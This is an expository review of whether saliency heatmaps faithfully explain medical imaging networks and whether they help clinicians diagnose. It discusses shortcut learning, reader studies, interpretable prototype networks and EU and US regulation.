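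According to the review *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, Jin and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on two tasks, grading brain tumours and identifying knee lesions. They judged all 16 inadequate for clinical use, partly because the heatmaps did not accurately reflect the networks' decisions.

### Shortcuts

A faithful heatmap can pass both randomization tests even when the network relies on a shortcut, such as using the marks of a portable X-ray machine to predict pneumonia. The network learned the shortcut in training, so scrambling the weights erases it and changes the heatmap. Scrambling the labels breaks the link between the shortcut and the diagnosis, which should also change the heatmap. The tests therefore cannot distinguish this network from one that learned to recognize pneumonia itself.

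The person looking at the heatmap then has to notice the failure. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes several cases where this worked. In one, experimenters trained a classifier on photographs in which wolves always stood in snow and huskies never did. It then labelled huskies in snow as wolves, and the explanation highlighted the snow. In another, heatmaps for the label "chocolate sauce" highlighted spoons, which often appear in pictures of chocolate sauce.

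*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) used explanation methods to show that a network drew on the edges of the chest film, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, when it should have relied on the lungs. Many other studies had trained networks on the same public collections, so those networks may have learned similar shortcuts. Some melanoma heatmaps highlighted dark corners, which is a comparable warning sign.

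Adebayo and colleagues tested this use of heatmaps more systematically in 2022 and found that they did not reliably reveal shortcuts the user did not already know about. The successes above are consistent with this finding. The wolf experimenters had planted the snow and knew what to look for. Spoons and film edges are easy to spot because they occupy their own part of the image, where nothing relevant to the label should be.

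A shortcut that overlaps with the anatomy is much harder to see in a heatmap. A radiologist might not question a highlighted patch on the diaphragm, because the base of the lung lies just above it. If images from one hospital are slightly sharper or brighter than those from another, that difference can act as a cue, but a heatmap cannot mark its location because it covers the whole image.

A randomization test also cannot detect demographic shortcuts. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) examines these shortcuts in networks that detect Alzheimer's disease on MRI. It ranks brain regions by their Grad-CAM values, both in networks that predict the diagnosis and in networks that predict a personal attribute such as sex or race, so that the rankings can be compared. A single overlay does not allow this comparison. If the overlay falls on the hippocampus, the network might have recognized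 the disease or estimated the patient's age from the same tissue.

Heatmaps can also cause false alarms. In almost all of Eitel and Ritter's Guided Backpropagation heatmaps, the edges of the brain received some attribution. Guided Backpropagation can outline edges even in an untrained network, so the heatmap alone cannot show whether the trained networks had learned something irrelevant, such as a trace left by the software that strips away the skull. A randomization test would help here, because if the edges were still highlighted with random weights, the highlighting would not be evidence of a shortcut.

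Researchers can check for a shortcut without guessing what it is by testing the network on patients from another hospital. Accuracy will often fall if the shortcut is absent there, though the fall does not identify it. If researchers already suspect a particular cue, they can remove it from the image or add it to one without the disease, and measure how much the prediction changes.

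## Do heatmaps help clinicians make better diagnoses?

Heatmaps seem to add little for clinicians who already see the network's prediction. Three studies, on brain tumours, diabetic eye disease and respiratory failure, compared the prediction alone with the prediction plus a heatmap. Adding the heatmap raised accuracy or sensitivity by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points. In the respiratory failure study, heatmaps also did not keep clinicians from being misled by networks that relied on a shortcut.

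To test whether heatmaps help, a study has to compare clinicians who see the model's prediction and a heatmap with clinicians who see only the prediction, because an accurate prediction improves diagnoses even without a heatmap. Comparing unaided clinicians with clinicians who see both doesn't show which of the two helped.

### Ratings and accuracy

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical imaging networks. Of these, 37 (72.5 per cent) used attribution methods, the family that includes heatmaps, and 20 of those used Grad-CAM.

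Of the 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust directly, 24 reported that explanations increased it, and 25 of the 33 that measured understanding found a benefit. In the largest survey of heatmaps, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly on both. But 21 of the 51 studies did not test whether explanations changed clinicians' diagnoses.

Of the 34 studies that measured decisions directly, Ud Din and colleagues count 23 as positive. This count overstates the benefit of explanations. In one of the 23, neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, but almost all of that gain came from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation, as Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere. Other studies in the count may have the same problem.

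Most of the studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60 per cent of them at high risk of bias. The largest study had 118 participants and provides the review's best evidence that counterfactual images (scans altered until the network changes its diagnosis) work better than heatmaps. Its participants were not medical experts, so the result may not apply to clinicians.

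### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

The neurosurgeon study is one of the few that measured the heatmap's effect separately. *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi et al., 2024) recruited 12 attending neurosurgeons, 2 fellows and 21 residents in Canada. Each participant classified the tumours in 25 MRI scans as either glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or lower-grade glioma.

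The physicians gave one answer for each scan on their own, a second after seeing the network's prediction, and a third after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap. The network was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

The physicians averaged 82.5 per cent unaided and 87.7 per cent with the prediction, a significant improvement ($p = 0.002$). With the heatmap they averaged 88.5 per cent, which was not significantly different from their average with the prediction alone ($p = 0.35$).

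Ud Din and colleagues add that 31 per cent of the decision changes prompted by explanations were wrong. The figure is correct, but it is based on only 13 changes, 4 of them wrong. If the changes were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 13 to 58 per cent. That range includes the 18 per cent of changes that were wrong after physicians had seen the prediction (8 of 44), so the heatmap may not have been any worse. More importantly, physicians changed their answer in fewer than 2 per cent of the 759 decisions in which they saw the heatmap.

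The paper's counts also make it possible to separate the scans on which the network was right from those on which it was wrong:

| Correct decisions by physicians | Network right (670 decisions) | Network wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 576 (86.0%) | 50 (56.2%) |
| With the prediction | 612 (91.3%) | 42 (47.2%) |
| With the prediction and heatmap | 616 (91.9%) | 43 (48.3%) |

The prediction helped physicians when it was right and harmed their decisions when it was wrong. The harm came from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice uncritically. A good explanation should reduce this bias by exposing bad predictions. Here, the heatmap led physicians to correct three answers where they had agreed with the network's mistake, but also to get two wrong that they had previously got right, for a net gain of one decision out of 89.

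An average over all scans can hide this kind of harm. Let $p$ be the share of cases on which the network is right, $a$ the clinicians' accuracy on those cases, and $b$ their accuracy on the rest. Their overall accuracy is

$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

With $p = 0.88$, a 1-point rise in $a$ offsets a drop of about 7 points in $b$. A heatmap that simply made clinicians more willing to agree with the network could therefore raise average accuracy while making the network's errors more dangerous.

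Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed to help because they gave no reasons or clinical features that would let a physician recognize a wrong prediction. The task may also have contributed, because a heatmap marks a location, while these physicians had to judge the type of a tumour they could probably find without help.

The study does not rule out a small benefit. Jin and colleagues calculated the sample size needed to detect the effect of the prediction, and they expected that effect to be large. Physicians also saw the heatmap only after committing to an answer twice, which may have discouraged them from changing it. But no group took a third look without a heatmap, so the 0.8-point gain could have come from extra time to think.

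Many of the physicians had little interest in the heatmaps. Before each heatmap appeared, they indicated in the survey whether they wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30 per cent of the scans. They were more likely to say yes when the network's answer differed from theirs, which is when an explanation should be most useful.

### Ophthalmologists grading diabetic eye disease

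*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) tested heatmaps as an aid to grading diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. Ten ophthalmologists graded photographs from a set of 1,796 covering 1,612 patients. They worked unaided, with a neural network's grades, or with both the grades and an Integrated Gradients heatmap.

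For moderate or worse disease, the ophthalmologists' sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes they detected) was 79 per cent unaided, 88 per cent with grades and 89 per cent with grades and heatmap, according to a summary by Ophthalmology 360. The grades therefore accounted for nine points of the ten-point gain. Specificity (the share of eyes without the disease that the ophthalmologists correctly cleared) stayed high in all three conditions.

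The heatmap improved accuracy for patients with retinopathy but reduced it for patients without. This may be because a heatmap usually highlights something even on a healthy eye, and a reader may mistake the highlighted spot for a lesion.

The overall effect then depends on how common the disease is. If a share $\pi$ of patients have it, and the heatmap raises accuracy by $g$ for them and lowers it by $l$ for everyone else, the net change is

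$$\pi g-(1-\pi)\,l$$

Suppose a heatmap improves diagnosis by $g$ on average for patients with the disease and worsens it by $l$ for patients without it. The heatmap helps overall only if the proportion of patients with the disease, $\pi$, is greater than $l/(g+l)$. If the gain and loss are the same size, more than half the patients must have the disease. Most patients in a screening programme do not, so the same heatmap could be useful in a specialist clinic and harmful in screening.

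Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* presented the study as showing that explanations can increase ophthalmologists' accuracy and confidence. This fits the results for diseased eyes but not for healthy ones. In most cases, grades alone worked as well as grades with a heatmap.

The ophthalmologists' reading time fell with practice, and it fell most when they had the heatmap. Some of the reading time that heatmaps add may therefore disappear as readers get used to them.

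### Can a heatmap expose a biased network?

If a network relies on a shortcut, a faithful heatmap should highlight it, and a clinician could then reject the prediction. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. MDedge reports 226 clinicians in the group with heatmaps and 231 in the group without.

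According to Healthcare Dive, each clinician read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Their accuracy without help was about 73 per cent.

A reasonably accurate network raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The difference of 1.5 points is about one extra correct diagnosis in 67 cases, but it could be due to chance because each clinician read only a few cases with this kind of network.

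The researchers also trained some networks to be biased. One of them predicted the patient's age, but the researchers presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps for the age network highlighted bone density and other signs of age, well outside the lungs, but they did not help clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

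These heatmaps correctly showed that the network was using irrelevant features. A more faithful saliency method would not have helped, because the clinicians either did not notice this or did not act on it. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the network. The shortcut in her trial was obvious, so a shortcut that overlaps with the lungs would probably be even harder to spot.

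Ud Din and colleagues describe another test of over-reliance, by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical information, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so flaws in a particular saliency method cannot explain the result. In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), physicians did not look at explanations any more closely when the advice was unsafe, which may be one reason the heatmaps did not help.

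Smaller trials had similar results. Natali and colleagues (2023) found no improvement when 16 orthopaedists saw colour-coded saliency maps in addition to predictions. In a 2025 study by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed support, which included maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the simplest one.

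Evidence from routine care is scarcer and harder to interpret. Ud Din and colleagues report that 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for COVID-19 pneumonia. Because the physicians received both together, the study did not measure the heatmap's effect separately. Any favourable trial that introduces both at once has the same limitation.

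### Explanations that did help

The clearest benefit came from explanations that gave a reason as well as a location. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas. In the first phase, they saw each image with only the network's prediction. In the second, they also saw a marked region and a written reason, such as radial lines at the lesion's edge, for the same images.

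Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent ($p = 0.013$). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The 2.8-point improvement amounts to a little under half an extra image diagnosed correctly per dermatologist.

The second phase always used images that the dermatologists had already seen, so some of the gain could come from practice. In the part of the study that tracked eye movements by webcam, the 51 dermatologists gained 3.2 points, which was statistically significant. In the part that used a dedicated eye tracker, the 25 dermatologists gained 2.3 points, which was not significant, though that group was small.

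This result supports the use of explanations, but it supports saliency maps only indirectly. Chanda's group trained the network on reasons and regions that dermatologists had annotated, whereas Grad-CAM and similar methods are applied to networks that learned only the diagnosis. The study's design also makes it impossible to tell whether the text or the marked region helped.

Studies of prostate MRI show a similar contrast. Ud Din and colleagues report that 10 radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places, and that such maps did not improve lesion detection in a companion study. Seven radiologists who used an interactive system based on clinical concepts understood it better and scored the scans more accurately. The studies differed in more than the type of explanation, so the comparison is only suggestive.

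Written explanations can also mislead clinicians. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 study in which radiologists received explanations from language models. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, but a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

A few results favour ordinary heatmaps. Famiglini and colleagues (2024) found that 16 clinicians were more accurate with class activation maps from lower layers of a network than with maps from higher layers, so the design of the map can matter. Two other studies in the review reported better diagnoses after clinicians received attribution-based explanations, but one had only four readers and the other only nine.

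### Why approval is weak evidence

Clinicians who rate a heatmap usually judge whether it looks medically sensible. In the neurosurgeon study, physicians rated how closely the highlighted area matched their own judgment. Their 744 ratings averaged 6.1 out of 10, and they often disagreed about the same heatmap.

The ratings did not reliably separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. Jin and colleagues illustrate four cases, in which the heatmaps for two correct predictions had average ratings of 7.3 and 3.1, and those for two incorrect predictions had average ratings of 4.1 and 6.7. The researchers chose these cases to show contrasting combinations of rating and correctness, and they raise a doubt about the true diagnosis in the case rated 6.7. Even so, the cases show that a heatmap can look plausible when the prediction is wrong and implausible when it is right.

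Approval is even less informative for a method that copies the image. Adebayo and colleagues show two Guided Backpropagation maps of a hand radiograph, one from the trained network and one from a network with random weights. A radiologist would have to rate the two maps about the same, so even a high rating would not be evidence that the map reflects anything the network learned.

This is a practical concern because researchers have shown Guided Backpropagation maps to clinicians. The review lists two such studies, a comparison of attribution methods for eye disease (Singh et al., 2020) and one for prostate cancer grading (Manz et al., 2025).

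Disapproval has the same weakness. The radiologists who disliked the prostate maps may have seen unfaithful maps, or faithful maps of a network that used the wrong part of the scan. Clinicians may also misjudge their own understanding. In another study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of output.

### Do maps that pass the randomization test help more?

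The reader studies above do not show whether heatmaps that pass randomization tests help clinicians more than heatmaps that fail. The neurosurgeons and the ophthalmologists each saw one kind of heatmap, and neither study compared it with a heatmap from a randomized network. The two methods used, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, also have mixed results on randomization tests, so neither clearly passes or fails.

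The small benefit in these trials could therefore mean that clinicians have little use for heatmaps, or that better heatmaps would help them more. The trial of biased networks and the mammography experiment favour the first explanation, at least for catching errors, because a poor saliency method was not the reason their heatmaps failed.

A direct test would give three groups of clinicians the same images and predictions. One group would see no heatmap, one would see heatmaps from the trained network, and one would see heatmaps from the same network with random weights. If the last two groups did equally well, any benefit over the first group would not come from what the network had learned. The trial would need to include wrong predictions and report the results for those cases separately.

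*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a similar idea outside imaging. The researchers shuffled the explanations for 10 cases of insulin dosing and showed them to clinicians without revealing that they were faulty. This let them compare how correct and faulty explanations affected dose accuracy and confidence.

For heatmaps, the main obstacle is the number of clinicians. If accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between clinicians, a trial needs about

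$$n=\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

clinicians in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$. In the neurosurgeon study, $\sigma$ was about 7 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 31 clinicians per group, but detecting 1.5 points, the benefit in Jabbour's trial, would take about 340. Three groups of that size would include more people than all 51 studies in the 2026 review combined. A crossover trial, in which each clinician reads some cases with each kind of heatmap, would probably need far fewer.

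## Should heatmaps still be offered as evidence for a diagnosis?

On current evidence, clinicians should not treat a heatmap from an ordinary diagnostic network as evidence for an individual patient's diagnosis. Heatmaps can still help developers find faults in a network if the saliency method has passed quantitative checks. Critics disagree about what should replace them. Some want networks trained to locate disease, others want thorough validation without explanations, and others want networks whose reasoning a person can follow.

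Part of the disagreement is about what a heatmap is for. A clinician could take a red patch on a lung to mean that the disease is there, that the network based its diagnosis on that area, or that the diagnosis is probably right. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false.

### Three things a heatmap might be evidence for

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does a randomization test help? |
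|---|---|---|
| The disease is here | Comparison with experts' marks, on patients like those the software will serve | Little, because a map can locate disease without depending on the diagnostic network |
| The network used this region | Randomization tests, then tests that cover or remove the region | Yes, because a map that ignores the weights cannot support the claim |
| This prediction can be trusted | Accuracy at other hospitals, and a measured difference between maps for right and wrong predictions | No |

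The location claim is the easiest to test, and heatmaps often do badly. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, the 2026 review for radiologists, cites a mammography study in which the map's highest value fell inside the expert-marked lesion for 41 per cent of Grad-CAM maps, 35 per cent of Eigen-CAM maps and 30 per cent of Grad-CAM++ maps.

To test whether the network used a region, researchers need to change that region and measure the effect on the prediction, which they can do without knowing where the disease is.

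The claim about trust needs the most evidence. Suppose a clinician sees a heatmap in a plausible place, and call this event $H$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the prediction is correct become

$$\text{odds}(\text{correct}\mid H)=\text{odds}(\text{correct})\times\frac{P(H\mid\text{correct})}{P(H\mid\text{wrong})}$$

A network that is right 90 per cent of the time might produce plausible heatmaps for 80 per cent of its correct predictions and 70 per cent of its wrong ones. Seeing a plausible heatmap would then raise the chance that a prediction is correct to only 91 per cent. If just 20 per cent of the wrong predictions had plausible heatmaps, the chance would rise to 97 per cent. Heatmaps are therefore useful for judging a prediction only if they look different when the network is wrong. In the brain tumour study by Jin and colleagues, neurosurgeons' ratings of the heatmaps did not reliably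 separate right predictions from wrong ones.

Surgeons noticed this gap in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, where saliency maps had the lowest average score of the explanation techniques tested. One surgeon commented, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions".

Other methods estimate a network's uncertainty directly, and the 2026 review describes two. One is to run the same image through the network many times with different units switched off, and the other is to compare the answers of several separately trained networks. If the answers vary widely, a radiologist should look at the case more closely. According to the review, these estimates can also be unreliable in a clinical setting that is new to the system.

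### Train a network to locate the disease

Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation network for locating disease. They point out that saliency methods were not designed for this task, although clinical researchers use them for it. In their tests on chest radiographs, networks trained on experts' marks located both diseases better than any of the eight saliency methods.

The main practical objection is that training requires many marked films. The networks in Arun's study were trained on thousands, and a hospital may not have that many cases of a rare disease.

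Another objection is that a detection network does not explain a separate diagnostic network. Suppose a product's diagnostic network identifies pneumonia from the marks of a portable X-ray machine, while its detection network draws a box around infected lung. The display would look convincing even though the box had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

Developers can avoid this by letting the detection network make the diagnosis. If it draws $K$ boxes with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the software can use the highest as the score for the whole film:

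$$p=\max_k p_k$$

The highest-scoring box then determines the diagnosis, and a radiologist can check that spot on the film. The network could still rely on shortcuts, because it may score a box partly on what surrounds it.

This design suits fractures and lung nodules, which have a definite location. It is less suitable for oedema, which can spread through both lungs, or for diagnoses that depend on information outside the image. Arun's recommendation is therefore sound for showing where an abnormality is, but it leaves the diagnoses of many networks unexplained.

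### Rely on validation

In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues argued that explanations cannot justify a decision about an individual patient, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation. They accept that explanations can help describe how a network behaves across many cases, but argue that users often cannot tell whether the explanation for a single case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises this argument and replies to it.

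A heatmap would look the same whether the network responded to an opacity or to a tube that crosses the same area. A radiologist who sees the opacity highlighted may therefore wrongly assume that the network recognized pneumonia there.

Explanations may also make people trust a system too much. In the University of Toronto's *Making AI more explainable in health care*, Ghassemi says her research suggests that people see explainable AI as more trustworthy even though it is less accurate. Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* in 2021. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they called the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression that one understands the network better.

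Supporters of validation often compare AI with drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. On this view, a network that improves diagnosis in a good trial does not need an explanation.

Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals do not have to choose between validation and explanation. They think validation should happen in any case, and that explanations can help developers discard a network that relies on something implausible before an expensive trial. They also think the comparison with drugs is poor, and argue that complex AI tools are more like radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because users need to understand how the machines can fail.

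For individual patients, Cinà and colleagues concede much of Ghassemi's argument about images. A single pixel has no meaning by itself, so if a heatmap highlights a kidney, the user cannot know whether the network recognized a kidney or something else in the same place. Their example of a useful explanation comes from health records, where a highlighted glucose value has a clear meaning that a doctor can check. This example supports explainable AI in general, but it does little to justify showing heatmaps to radiologists.

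Validation also has limits. An accuracy of 95 per cent does not show whether the network is wrong about the current patient. Testing at a second hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both. If both hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, a network could do well at both by relying on signs of the machine. These are good reasons to examine how the network reaches its answers, but a clinician is unlikely to resolve either problem by glancing at one heatmap.

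### Build networks whose reasoning people can follow

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start. Her main objection to saliency maps is that they show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses that part. In her example, a photograph of a husky, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

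Researchers often show only the heatmap for the correct class, which hides how similar the maps for other classes can look. A heatmap centred on a breast mass could accompany either a benign or a malignant diagnosis, and a radiologist could not tell from the map which features of the mass had affected the diagnosis.

Rudin also argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the network perfectly could replace it. This is persuasive against explanations that try to imitate the whole network, but a narrower explanation can be incomplete and still be true. An example is a measurement showing that covering a region of the image lowers the predicted probability from 90 to 30 per cent.

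In *IAIA-BL* (2021), Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, including Rudin, applied Rudin's approach to mammograms. Their network classifies the border of a breast mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (with spikes), and uses the result to predict whether the mass is malignant. They wanted the network to give reasons because doctors recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2 per cent chance of malignancy, and a bare prediction of "benign" or "malignant" is of little help with that decision.

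The network works as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the cropped mammogram into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each described by 512 numbers.
2. The network compares every patch with 11 prototypes, which are patches from training images that represent the three types of border.
3. If $d$ is the squared distance between a patch and a prototype, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, their similarity is

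$$s=\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

4. For each prototype, the network averages the nine highest similarities.
5. It combines the 11 averages into a score for each type of border, then combines those three scores into a probability of malignancy.

The similarity is high when a patch nearly matches the prototype and close to zero when the two are very different. A radiologist can see which training image the network matched to the new mass, how strong the match was and how much it added to the score. The network uses these numbers to make its prediction, so a separate saliency method isn't needed to reconstruct them.

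The network classified 83 per cent of 78 test images correctly, with a 95 per cent interval of 75 to 92 per cent. Always choosing the most common border type would have been right about 43 per cent of the time, if the test images had the same mix as the full collection. Barnett and colleagues observed no loss of accuracy compared with VGG-16, an ordinary network trained on the same data, even though they gave VGG-16 an advantage by choosing the version that did best on the test images. However, with so few images and such a wide interval, the test could easily have missed a modest loss.

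The network also handles a limited task. Radiologists had already drawn a box around each mass, so the network did not have to find it. The researchers also left out 579 of the collection's 1,136 images, about half, because the masses had obscured borders, and another 41 with microlobulated borders (borders with many small bulges). Obscured borders are a poor guide to malignancy and usually call for more imaging, which is why the researchers excluded them, but a product for routine use would still have to deal with them.

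An earlier version shows that interpretable networks can learn shortcuts too. It had high accuracy on the validation images but relied on parts of the mammogram that were irrelevant to the border. To correct this, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the border on 30 images. Let $A$ be the enlarged map of similarities to a prototype, and let $m$ be 1 outside the marked area and 0 inside it. For prototypes of the correct border type, training then added a penalty of

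$$\lVert m\odot A\rVert_2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. The penalty grows when the prototype matches irrelevant tissue. Thirty detailed outlines are far fewer than the thousands of marks in Arun's study, although the network also learned from boxes around the other masses.

The network's similarity maps are also heatmaps and share some of the usual weaknesses. The similarity score is exactly what the network used, but the highlighted location is approximate because the software enlarges a 14 by 14 grid to the size of the image, and each patch draws on a larger area than its grid cell. Developers should therefore test built-in maps too. For qZACH-ViT's built-in maps, the result of the weight test depended on the similarity measure.

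Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her best evidence comes from structured data, such as tables of age and criminal history, where simple models often do as well as complex ones. For images, she says only that prototype networks have so far been about as accurate as the networks they were based on. The mammography results are consistent with this, but they cover only one narrow task.

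She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems more practical for radiology, because for many diagnoses nobody yet knows how well an interpretable network would perform. The 2026 review also favours interpretable models when they perform comparably, but it describes methods such as saliency maps as crucial for auditing the black boxes now in use.

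### Keep heatmaps for finding faults

The best case for keeping heatmaps is that they can help developers. In the mammography study, the earlier network's validation accuracy looked fine, but the problem was visible in its maps. Developers can also look at many maps at once, which fits Ghassemi's view that explanations are more useful across many cases than for one patient.

Researchers could, for instance, measure how much of each heatmap falls outside the lungs in 1,000 chest films and compare the results between hospitals. If the share is much higher at one hospital, they can remove the suspected cue from the images and see whether the predictions change. The evidence would then come from this second experiment, with the heatmap used only to decide where to look.

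Developers should run a randomization test before they use saliency maps to look for shortcuts, because a bad saliency method can lead them to search for a shortcut that does not exist. Even if the method passes, maps that show no sign of a shortcut are weak evidence that the network is sound, because developers can miss a shortcut they do not suspect.

Young and colleagues suggested showing clinicians a map with each prediction, because checking every map in a large test set would be impractical. A map that highlights the wrong area would serve as a warning that the prediction may be unreliable, but clinicians would not treat a map on the lesion as evidence that the prediction is correct.

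The asymmetry is sensible, but the warning would work only if heatmaps rarely missed the lesion when the prediction was right. Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and the heatmap misses the lesion in 80 per cent of the wrong predictions and 50 per cent of the right ones. Clinicians would get 530 warnings, 450 of them about correct predictions.

A false alarm rate of 50 per cent is plausible. In Saporta and colleagues' study, when the model correctly detected a support device, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell outside the device 64 per cent of the time. Some of those points would have been close to the device, so a rule that reacted only to distant points would raise fewer false alarms.

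Clinicians also have to act on the heatmap's warning, and in Jabbour's trial of biased networks they mostly did not. Software could instead measure how much of the heatmap lies outside the relevant organ and display a written warning. Clinicians would then not need to interpret the colours, but developers would have to show in a trial that the written warning helps.

Cinà and colleagues argue that the answer to misuse is better training. They point out that many researchers misunderstand p-values, but that this is not a good reason to abandon significance testing. Such training could include the 2026 review's advice that, if two saliency methods disagree strongly about the same image, a radiologist should check the validation data and report the disagreement to the vendor, not simply pick the map that matches their own opinion.

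### What regulators require

Neither American nor European rules require a randomization test, as far as two reviews from 2026 describe them. The rules deal mainly with the information manufacturers give users and leave the choice of explanation method open.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates imaging AI as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but not software that analyses medical images. According to the review for radiologists, adding an explanation does not make such software exempt.

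The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, followed by principles on transparency in June 2024. Under the transparency principles, manufacturers should describe a device's intended use, performance, limitations and data, how they will monitor it and, where appropriate, how the model works. Both sets are non-binding, and the review does not list tests of saliency maps in either.

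The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering human oversight, logging, performance and limitations.

The Act does not say how providers should achieve this. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, describe it as technology-neutral and note that it does not prescribe heatmaps or any other explanation method. A manufacturer can therefore leave heatmaps out. If a product does display heatmaps, its instructions should arguably explain what they can and cannot show, since users have to interpret them as part of the output. A failed weight test would be an important limitation to disclose.

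These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to the following dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Standalone systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Patients will not gain a right to a heatmap either. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but not those involving medical devices. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also creates no general right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted medical decision. Rudin notes that even where such a right exists, it is unclear whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. A poor heatmap might therefore satisfy a rule that required only an explanation.

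According to the 2026 review, radiology has no generally accepted standard for judging the quality of an explanation, but one is likely to emerge along the lines of existing guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy. Vendors can therefore advertise explainable results without giving hospitals any way to compare them.

### What commercial products show

Some products avoid heatmaps. Barbosa and colleagues describe commercial software for radiographs that draws labelled boxes around fractures, dislocations and other abnormalities. A box labelled as a fracture shows the radiologist where there may be one, and a hospital can check how often the boxes are right by comparing them with experts' marks.

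Clinical practices also use saliency maps as a quality assurance tool for AI that reads images such as chest X-rays, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. Using them this way treats them as evidence that a prediction can be trusted, which is the claim with the least support.

It is unclear whether any vendor has published a randomization test of the heatmaps in its product. Hospitals and independent researchers usually cannot run one because they have no access to the network's weights, as was the case for Zhang and colleagues with their vendor's prototype. The vendor could easily run the weight test.

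A hospital can run some checks without access to the network's weights if the software accepts altered images. Using a set of its own images, it can cover the highlighted region, then cover a region of the same size elsewhere instead, and compare how much the predicted probability drops. If the drops are about the same, the heatmap is probably not showing what the network used. The hospital can also ask the vendor which saliency method the product uses, how often its heatmaps highlight the diseased area, and how they change when the network's weights are randomized.
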